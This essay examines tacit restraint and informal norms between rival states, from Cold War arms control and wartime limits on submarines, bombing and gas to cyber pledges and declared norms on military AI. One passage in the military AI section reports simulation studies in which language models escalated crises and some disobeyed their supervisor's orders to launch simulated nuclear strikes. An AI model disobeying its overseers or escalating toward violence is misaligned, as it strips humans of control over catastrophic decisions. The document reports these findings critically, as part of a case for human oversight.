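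Norms can also disappear. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn 2016) uses six case studies to examine what happens when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. A precise norm dies if the wider situation is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable setting survives but comes to cover less. The Cold War cases show a similar pattern. SALT II had exact ceilings, and the United States ended its observance of them by putting into service one bomber more than they allowed. The understanding on Cuba outlasted several visits by Soviet submarines, partly because nobody had defined an "operational" visit. Precise limits are easier to check, as Schelling's argument for simple lines implies, but they are also harder to adapt when circumstances change.

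*Why norms rarely die* disputes claims that the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare are dead or dying. It argues that norms survive even as compliance rises and falls and governments add exceptions. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) finds that some scholars judge a norm by its legal status, others by compliance or by how far states agree on it. A violation can even develop a norm, as Lesch found in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (2023), a study of how international institutions have handled torture. Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test had a similar effect when the United States responded with a moratorium. But a norm shared by 190 states can survive one violator much more easily than a norm between two rivals can.

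### Why governments avoid treaties

In a 1991 article, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006), Charles Lipson gave four reasons for keeping an agreement informal. Governments may want to avoid a visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the terms easy to change, or act quickly. Kennedy and Khrushchev had only days to settle the Cuban missile crisis, whereas the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete, and SALT II took seven and then failed to win ratification.

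Secret agreements are now nearly always informal, because democracies ratify treaties in public and the United Nations registers them. But secrecy can confuse a government's own officials. After the Second World War, West European governments quietly helped the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. Congress, unaware of this, passed a law in 1951 to cut off aid to allies that refused to help.

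The speed of change also affects how formal an agreement is. The oil producers' cartel, OPEC, kept its quotas informal so that it could adjust them as the market moved. Arms control agreements have mostly been treaties. Lipson attributes this to weapons taking years to build and being visible to rivals, which let governments predict what they would give up by accepting a limit. AI is more like the oil market, because its capabilities change within months and a detailed treaty could be out of date before legislatures had ratified it. On this reasoning, a first written agreement on AI would probably be informal, short-lived and easy to revise, which would also make it easy to abandon.

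A treaty would be harder to abandon because it puts more of a state's reputation at stake. Lipson points out that a government facing war or an economic crisis, when this restraint matters most, cares less about how others will see it in ten years. A government that believed it or its rival was months from superintelligence might reason the same way.

Lipson is also skeptical that informal agreements lead to formal ones. He writes that most are "simply not the beginning of a more inclusive process of cooperation". Governments design them for one purpose and often have no wish to extend them. His examples include trade and extradition as well as security, so few informal deals become formal partly because many were never meant to. His argument is still a reason to doubt that an understanding on AI would turn into a treaty unless both governments wanted one from the start.

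Restraint can look like an agreement even when there is no understanding to write down. In the early Cold War, the United States did little to loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Lipson thinks Washington held back because intervention was dangerous and unlikely to work, not because of a tacit bargain over spheres of influence. To tell the difference, he proposes looking at how governments react when restraint ends. The other side should complain of betrayal and regret its own concessions if there was a bargain, but should only be surprised if there was none.

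*The Concept of Legalization*, an article in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, separates three dimensions of formality: whether states accept a legal obligation, how precise the rules are, and whether a third party interprets and applies them. The expired SALT II limits were very precise but created no legal obligation. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did create one, but it was vague about distance and left the two navies to settle complaints themselves. Lawyers call agreements that are weak on one or more of these dimensions "soft law".

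Soft law restricts states less than binding law does, and it suits rivals who may wrongly accuse each other of violations. Punishment between states usually hurts both sides, so a stricter agreement deters more violations, but each real or imagined violation does more harm to everyone.

### When practice becomes law

States can create law without writing a treaty. The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) require both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*) for a rule of customary law to exist. Even a consistent practice is only a usage if states do not regard it as law.

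Restraint is hard to turn into law because a state may have many reasons for not acting. According to United Nations guidance, cases about prohibitions often depend on whether states accept that they have a legal duty not to act. Practice that goes against a state's clear interests is better evidence of such a duty than practice that requires no sacrifice. The non-use of nuclear weapons meets the requirement of practice but not that of acceptance as law, because the nuclear powers do not agree that the law always forbids using them.

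The right to fly satellites over other countries developed more easily. West and Azcárate Ortega point out that no state protested against Sputnik, and that the Outer Space Treaty later codified the practice. Silence is stronger evidence of acceptance when a government knows about an act and is harmed by it.

The same reasoning applies to AI sabotage. To create a rule against attacking each other's data centers, the United States and China would have to both refrain from such attacks and publicly state that they consider them illegal. Other countries would not need to join, because a few states can have a customary rule of their own.

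### The cases compared

The table covers restraints that led to some kind of text. It leaves out poison gas and SALT II, where the text came first.

| Text | What came first | What prompted it | Who negotiated | How a breach would show | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A halt that collapsed in 1961 | Fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis | American, British and Soviet diplomats | Distant sensors | Underground tests |
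| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 (nuclear weapons in orbit) | A UN resolution of 1963 | Fear that the arms race would spread to space | Diplomats at the UN | Launches are visible, but cargoes are hard to inspect | Conventional weapons in orbit |
| "Oral note" on Cuba, 1970 | Letters and oral promises | The base at Cienfuegos | Kissinger and Dobrynin | Aerial photographs | Port visits and exile raids |
| Spy satellite clauses, 1972 | About nine years of tolerance | The need to count missiles | Arms control delegations | The owner would notice interference | Anti-satellite weapons |
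| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Years of harassment | Collisions and a coming summit | Naval officials and officers | The victim sees it | Submarines and fixed distances |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | National moratoria | The end of the Cold War | Diplomats from many countries | A monitoring network, which may miss tiny blasts | Simulations and tests without a chain reaction |
| UN resolution on anti-satellite tests, 2022 | A long pause, then tests by four states | Russia's 2021 test and the American pledge | Diplomats at the UN | Debris | Interceptors launched into orbit, jamming and wartime use |
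| Declarations on nuclear war, 1985–2026 | Non-use since 1945 | Summits and fear of war | Leaders and their advisers | Everyone would know | Threats and, arguably, single strikes |

Only the spy satellite clauses clearly went from tacit practice to a binding agreement that entered into force. By the time a treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, the UN had already called on states to refrain from placing them there. Negotiators left something important out of every agreement, often what was hardest to check, such as underground tests, or what one side most wanted to keep, such as the American navy's freedom to approach Soviet ships.

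### Which conditions matter

A scare often explains when governments start to negotiate, but they can reach agreements without one. They agreed to the 1972 clauses without a crisis over satellites, and banned blinding lasers without a crisis too. A scare also does not reliably produce rules. After a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance plane in 2001, the two countries took more than a decade to agree on detailed rules for such encounters.

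The United States and China did eventually sign those rules, even though China wants the American ships and planes to leave. This suggests that rivals can agree on a text with little shared interest. But their confrontations have continued. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, both wanted to sail freely, and they changed some of their behavior in response to complaints. A narrow shared interest therefore seems to matter more for whether an agreement works than for whether rivals sign one.

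Observability has a clearer effect on what negotiators put in the text. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is an exception, since it didn't provide for inspecting satellites before launch. Land-based and submarine missiles were already better ways to deliver nuclear weapons, so neither side had much to gain from cheating. In the repeated game, a low chance of detection (q) is tolerable when the temptation to cheat (T) is also low.

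Specialists from each side seem to help most with working out the details. Kissinger and Dobrynin settled the Cienfuegos affair without naval experts and left "operational" undefined. The confusion over New START in February 2026 also followed talks in which the State Department's arms control officials took little part. But regular contact between officials is not enough by itself, as the American and Chinese defense ministries have shown since 1998.

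Most of these texts required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in a 1996 article, also in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception, because it required both superpowers to destroy an entire class of weapons. It resulted from years of hard bargaining rather than a habit of restraint, and the United States deployed new missiles in Europe during those years. Promising to forgo superintelligence would be a major sacrifice for a government that expected to win the race. If the 1987 treaty is a guide, each side would have to get something valuable in return, and a record of tacit restraint would not be enough.

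These tests are rough because eight cases are too few to separate five conditions that often occur together, and several cases involve the same two governments in the same decade.

### Restraint that nobody wrote down

Informal restraint that never became a written agreement is hard to count, and missing cases could greatly lower the share that contributed to a treaty. Four of Bunn and Holloway's seven Cold War attempts, or 57%, did so. If historians had missed another 20 cases that led to no treaty, the share would be 4 out of 27, or about 15%. Nobody knows how many such cases there were, but Schelling's examples from 1960 suggest that there were at least some.

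The bias also affects the list of conditions. A study of successful agreements will find that many followed a scare, but not how many scares led to no agreement. Some restraint also stayed unwritten because it worked. Two governments satisfied with an informal arrangement may see no reason to reopen it, so the lack of a written agreement is not always a failure.

### How a text can weaken restraint

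Writing down a limit also shows what remains allowed, such as underground tests after 1963 or Soviet port calls in Cuba after 1970. A vaguer expectation might have made both superpowers more cautious, but it would also have given each fewer grounds for complaint against the other.

Asking for formal approval can expose how little support an arrangement has. American presidents were already refraining from nuclear tests when the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. The moratorium survived, but the vote showed other governments that the Senate would not make it permanent. A president could weaken an informal understanding on AI in a similar way by submitting it as a treaty and losing the vote.

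In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan suggest that too much outside enforcement of international agreements could make states less willing to cooperate on their own. They draw on studies of private contracts, which give some evidence that outside penalties have this effect on people. Applying those findings to states is an analogy, and rival great powers rarely face an outsider strong enough to coerce them.

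For AI, the more immediate danger is probably that a written agreement will seem to permit whatever it doesn't list. A ban on physically attacking data centers would be fairly easy to define, but an intelligence agency could read it as permission to corrupt a rival's training data. Negotiators could reduce that risk by adding that the parties do not accept an act merely because the text doesn't mention it.

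## Why tacit restraint collapses

A state that breaks an informal limit usually wants what the limit forbids and thinks it can get away with it. A breach seems safer when it is hard to observe or easy to deny. New technology can make the forbidden act more valuable or make the limit more dangerous to follow.

### Observability

Observability is how likely a rival is to notice a breach, and how soon. Letting the rival inspect would improve it, but governments often refuse, for reasons Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

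In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another tries to monitor it. A deal between them has a transparency requirement, which is that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the discount factor, this means that

[p + d(1 − p)] × L ≥ pG − c.

Here p is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and d is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. L is the most the cheater could lose if the deal ended, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than with punishment, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose p is 5%, L is 10 and c is 1. The rival then needs at least a 37% chance of detecting the work if G is 100, and at least 63% if G is 150.

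Inspections must also leave the inspected state secure. Inspectors may learn where to aim missiles or how weak an army is, and if they learn too much, their government will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Suppose inspectors learn too much once inspections have a 50% chance of detecting a violation. The two states in the example could then agree to give up the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one.

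Coe and Vaynman find that two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying. A state with perfect monitoring would notice cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. This result assumes that monitoring is free and can detect cheating with near certainty.

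Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of restraint that failed because others could not see it, although the United Nations had imposed that restraint after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programs and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 invasion would not have happened if inspectors could have confirmed the suspension without endangering Saddam. That is probably too strong, since Congress had supported removing him since 1998.

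Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. But aircraft factories could switch from making airliners to making bombers. France wanted inspections, which had worked in defeated Germany. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help it against a German attack.

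Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries then signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

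Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not that the trade-off caused the spending. Other explanations also fit some of the cases. An American proposal similar to SALT I failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of the SALT I talks to better satellites. But by the time of those talks, the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in missiles, which made equal limits more attractive to Moscow.

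Tacit restraint has no inspectors, so it can cover only what each side's own intelligence services can detect. An AI laboratory may be more like one of Saddam Hussein's palaces than a shipyard, because the evidence of compliance is kept beside the secrets a government most wants to protect.

### Deniability

Deniability is a state's ability to disown an act because others cannot prove who did it. Even an obvious breach can therefore go unpunished.

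Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, showed how much damage a state could do with a cyberattack. It made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings, and it probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Journalists reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither government has officially acknowledged this. Stuxnet broke no agreed limit because none existed, and governments began serious negotiations over limits on cyber operations only afterwards.

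In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither country would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of intellectual property to help its companies compete. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, as Burke (2021) explains in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*. They also agreed to set up a hotline and two high-level working groups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

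Chinese intrusions did fall, but the decline began too early for the understanding to have caused most of it. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examines 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that the security company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Researchers counted more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye suggests several causes:

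- Xi was centralizing the military's hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain.
- FireEye and others had publicly exposed Chinese operations since 2013.
- The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in 2015.

FireEye could see only part of the hacking, so some of the decline may reflect hackers who hid better. But FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it has little reason to play down the threat. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that American intelligence officials quietly agreed that attacks had fallen.

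The improvement did not last. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that Chinese hackers had resumed breaking the agreement in 2017, according to SC Media. In 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds of the agreement", according to China Economic Review's *US accuses China of breaking Obama-era cybertheft agreement*. But Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* points out that an American counterintelligence report that year still put Chinese activity below its level before September 2015.

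Breaches were also hard to prove. CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the terms. The rule depended on why a hacker stole something, and a stolen navigation system can help both an airline and an air force. The word "knowingly" also let each government deny responsibility for its contractors. One group, APT10, broke into companies that manage other firms' computers, which potentially gave it access to thousands of networks, according to The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for*.

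Burke offers several explanations for the breakdown. China may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or Xi may have seen it as a personal commitment that ended when Obama left office. The Trump administration also began to treat economic security as national security, which made it easier for Beijing to do the same. Another likely reason is that the United States had no restraint of its own to withdraw, since it said it did not steal secrets for its companies. It had to rely on sanctions and indictments instead. According to The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h*, the Australian researchers thought China had concluded that other governments would tolerate thefts if they were fewer and better hidden.

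A broader norm was no more effective. In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in violation of international law. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but the United States did not charge Russian military intelligence officers with the attack until 2020.

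The norm also leaves room for pre-positioning, in which a state breaks into a network and keeps its access for a later attack. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, began entering infrastructure networks in Guam and the mainland United States in mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. The group has not caused a known blackout, so Beijing could say that the group has damaged nothing, although Beijing denies the intrusions altogether.

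Exposure did not stop Volt Typhoon. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group built another network of hacked devices after an American crackdown. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the group rotates these devices rapidly and has used them to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks. The United States has named the culprit for years, so a lack of proof now explains little about why the hacking continues. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that the country lacks both adequate defenses and a credible deterrent.

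### When secrecy helps

Deniability can also keep a breach from escalating. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes hide an intervention, or help each other hide it, to keep a war limited. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea for two years. American officials knew and kept the secret too, as Arbitter (2020) recounts in *Book Review*. If the public had known, hawks might have demanded a wider war. By acting covertly, Moscow could also show Washington that it wanted to limit its role, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*.

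In Carson's cases, as Preble notes, the rival usually knows who is involved and only the public does not. The rival can therefore still retaliate or complain in private. Cyberattackers want to hide their identity from the victim too. This anonymity offers less protection against escalation, because the victim may do nothing or may blame the wrong state.

Cyber operations can move from one kind of secrecy to the other. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If the report is correct, Beijing was using a hidden capability to send a warning. Iran could play down the damage from Stuxnet, which would have been much harder after an air strike. Deniability probably weakens a norm while making each breach less likely to start a war.

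### Submarines and the prize rules

Technological change can undermine a limit that both sides once found easy to keep. Under the prize rules, a warship had to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. A cruiser could do this fairly easily, but a submarine had to surface, where it was vulnerable to guns and aircraft, and it had no room for prisoners.

Germany abandoned these rules in the First World War, which helped bring the United States into the war. The major powers nevertheless applied them to submarines in 1930, and Britain and Germany reaffirmed them in 1936. When war began in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to comply because he still hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States.

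The order failed on the first day of the war with Britain. On 3 September the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. The captain said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, doubts that confusion alone explains the attack, because the evening was clear and the submarine was close. He blames military culture, an armed service's beliefs about how best to fight. German submariners had trained to attack merchant shipping aggressively and received instructions on the prize rules only on the eve of war.

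Britain thought the attack was deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the rules. German submariners cited these measures to argue for unrestricted attacks, and by October Germany was attacking British ships largely without restriction. In late September, a German naval staff memo had proposed silently approving attacks on darkened ships in some areas, provided that captains recorded them as mistakes. German officers later testified that the navy never issued the proposal as an order.

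The British navy, by contrast, valued battleships and thought of submarines mainly as scouts and as weapons against warships. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, then had to dive when a German aircraft appeared. The *Bremen* was carrying troops and was a legitimate target, so the *Salmon* could have torpedoed it without warning.

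### Bombers and the limits on attacking cities

No treaty protected cities from bombers, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the war not to bomb undefended civilians. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the collapse of this restraint to an accident. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers aiming for aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London hit the city instead. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then began the Blitz.

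Legro's account makes the accident less important. British bombers had attacked Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, possibly without permission, and the government approved a bombing offensive four days later. Germany did not respond in kind, and Hitler reportedly dismissed the raids as the work of someone who had lost his head. The August raid on London involved only 12 bombers and killed four people, so Churchill had good reason to suspect a mistake. But he had been asking about an attack on Berlin since July, and the raid gave him an occasion for one.

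Legro again points to military culture. Britain's air force had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's morale, while Germany's air force had prepared mainly to support the army. Britain's position also mattered because, after France fell, bombers were one of its few means of attacking Germany directly.

The technology made a partial limit hard to keep, even for a government that wanted to keep it. In 1941 the Butt Report, a British study of photographs taken by bombers, found that only one in three aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Night bombers were not accurate enough to follow a rule that allowed attacks on factories but not on the houses around them.

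### Why the armies of Europe did not use gas

The restraint on poison gas survived the same war, although it protected soldiers and not the prisoners the Nazi regime murdered in gas chambers. It survived many accidents. In 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge and killed several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered this, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas killed many people, and the Allies tried to cover up the cause.

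At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied chemical depot, and gas drifted towards the German lines. According to a British wartime official whom Legro cites, the Allied commander told his German counterpart that the gas release was an accident, and the German believed him. Either side could have treated such incidents as a reason to begin gas warfare.

Fear of retaliation helped prevent this. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where their opponents could not respond in kind. But Britain and Germany also feared being bombed, and they still bombed each other's cities.

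The difference is partly that neither army much wanted to use gas. Germany relied on fast armored advances, and chemical weapons would have jammed its supply lines and slowed its troops. British officers disliked the civilian chemists and special units that gas warfare required. In 1944 Britain's military chiefs refused to replace explosive and incendiary bombs with gas because they knew the existing bombs worked. Gas was still useful, but both countries preferred other weapons. British planners called gas "a potential weapon of great value" after tests in 1939, and the head of German chemical warfare thought a surprise gas attack would have a clear advantage. "No gas" was also the kind of simple line that Schelling recommended, unlike a rule about which parts of a city to bomb.

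Legro compares military culture with three other explanations across seven episodes and finds that only culture predicts every outcome. The common theory that armed forces always push for escalation predicts three. The result is impressive, but Legro did the scoring himself, the episodes involve only two countries, and a service's beliefs may partly reflect what its country needs. On the last point, he replies that Britain neglected submarines even when it expected to fight Japan, an island nation that depended on shipping.

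### Which breakdowns could better detection have prevented?

The table adds earlier cases to those above. The last column is a judgment about what would have happened, so it is uncertain.

| Restraint | Could the rival see the breach? | Would better detection have saved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship limits, mid-1930s | Yes, Japan announced its withdrawal | No |
| Prize rules, 1939 | Yes, but Britain misread the first sinking | Probably not |
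| Limits on bombing cities, 1940 | Yes | No |
| Nuclear test halt, 1961 | Yes, Moscow announced the new tests | Probably not |
| SALT II limits, 1986 | Launchers yes, some missile features no | Perhaps for a while |
| Iraqi disarmament, 2003 | There was no active program to see | Possibly, if inspections had been safe for Saddam |
| Understanding on commercial hacking, by 2017 | Often, but its purpose was unclear | Only with stronger penalties |

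Tacit restraint collapses mainly because a government no longer finds it worthwhile, as happened with the nuclear test halt and SALT II. New technology often causes this, but a desperate war or a change of government can too. Most of the states in the table broke their limits openly or did not hide the breach for long. Better detection would have given their rivals more warning, but it would not have changed what those states wanted.

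Deniability ranks second as a cause of collapse. It helped hackers exploit the vague terms of 2015 and slowed punishment, but Volt Typhoon has continued long after the United States identified it. Poor observability ranks last, though it probably matters much more in preventing restraint from starting, as it did with air forces between the wars. That ranking may also be too low, because a list of known breakdowns leaves out breaches that nobody discovered.

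Better information about a rival's intentions could have delayed the collapse of restraint in some cases. Britain knew within hours that the *Athenia* had sunk, but not that Hitler had forbidden such attacks. A direct channel between the two navies, like the one American and Soviet officers created in 1972, might have given Britain that information. But it probably would not have saved the prize rules for long, because Germany's best chance of defeating Britain at sea was to sink the merchant ships that supplied it.

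## Declared norms on military AI

Governments can use public statements to tell rivals what they intend, and since 2023 they have made many about how their armed forces should use AI. None creates a legal duty. The older cases suggest four questions about each statement. Does it forbid something a state wants to do? Would a rival notice a breach? Have the critical states, here chiefly the United States, China and Russia, joined? Has any government accepted a disadvantage to keep it?

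### Promises of good practice

The least demanding norms concern procedure. In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised version that November. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to check that military AI complies with international law, test it, train its users and have senior officials oversee high-risk uses. These states should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

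The declaration bans no weapon and no use of AI. It required almost no change from the United States, because the Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and already reviewed new weapons for legality. Most armies have their own reasons to take such precautions, since untested software can kill their own soldiers. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India had not. The declaration does not provide for inspections, and a rival could hardly tell from outside whether an army had trained its officers properly.

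The Netherlands and South Korea began a parallel series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM.

| Summit | Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

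The Hague text did little more than call for responsible use and further discussion. The Seoul text was more specific and included human control over nuclear weapons. In Spain, governments were asked to affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, keep clear chains of command and, where national security allowed, share information about how they oversee military AI. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine agreed. Russia stayed outside the process. The Dutch hosts had not invited it to the first summit because of its invasion of Ukraine.

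Support therefore fell as the texts became more concrete, but politics also contributed. The United States changed presidents between the second and third summits, and delegates in Spain said that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments reluctant to sign. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. The principles restrict little, but some governments may have expected them to lead to stricter rules later.

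### The votes at the United Nations

UN resolutions on military AI mostly commit states to more discussion. The table gives votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The figures on autonomous weapons come from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, both from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The 2024 figures on military AI come from the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the rest come from Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

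| Year | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2024 | Military AI in general | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2025 | Military AI in general | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 115 | 8 | 44 |

Only North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution on military AI. The United States voted for it, then voted against a similar one a year later, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The American delegation said the new resolution risked leading towards a "global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the resolution only convened a three-day informal meeting in Geneva at which states could compare views.

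The totals have barely changed since. In October 2026, 163 states backed that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is a large majority, but most of those states could not build the most advanced military AI, so they gave up nothing by voting to limit it.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, but both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. A month after the Lima meeting, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

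Few leaders would want to give a machine the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The exception is leaders who fear that a first strike could kill them before they can respond. In the 1980s, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic retaliation system for that situation, but instead built Perimeter, which left the final step to officers in a bunker. Even a government with a strong motive to automate the decision fully chose not to, although no agreement prohibited it.

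Experiments with language models give governments another reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Those models are now old and the crises were invented, so the results don't show what a current system would do in a real command post. Given these results, a general might still want a person in charge even if no rival promised the same.

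The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. This is a large gap, because a president with a few minutes to decide depends on what the warning systems report. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces relies on AI to analyze incoming information, and that part of the plan is to connect nuclear command to the same network. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human could make the final decision and still be badly misled. The American, British and French promise of 2022 was broader than the Lima sentence because it also covered actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision.

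A rival could not easily check either promise. An automatic launch system deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a government might have reason to reveal one, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

A 2025 UN resolution on nuclear command systems called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control. The United States and Russia voted against it in committee. UN records list Britain and France among the opponents too when the full General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France therefore rejected a text asking for the human control they had promised in 2022. They probably objected more to the forum than to the principle, because the resolution also encouraged all member states to examine the risks of AI in nuclear command, a subject nuclear powers prefer to keep to themselves. The vote suggests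 that they will promise human control on their own terms but do not want other countries to supervise it.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A ban on such weapons would require much more than the other norms do, because armies want these weapons. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that finds its own target can keep going. Software can also control far more drones at once than pilots can.

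States have discussed the subject in Geneva for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, called for a firm mandate to negotiate. Their plan was for a group of experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable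 for binding rules. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war.

The decision came at a conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that criticized the outcome. Russia first held up the conference by blocking its agenda. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening other delegations had put every operative part of it in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

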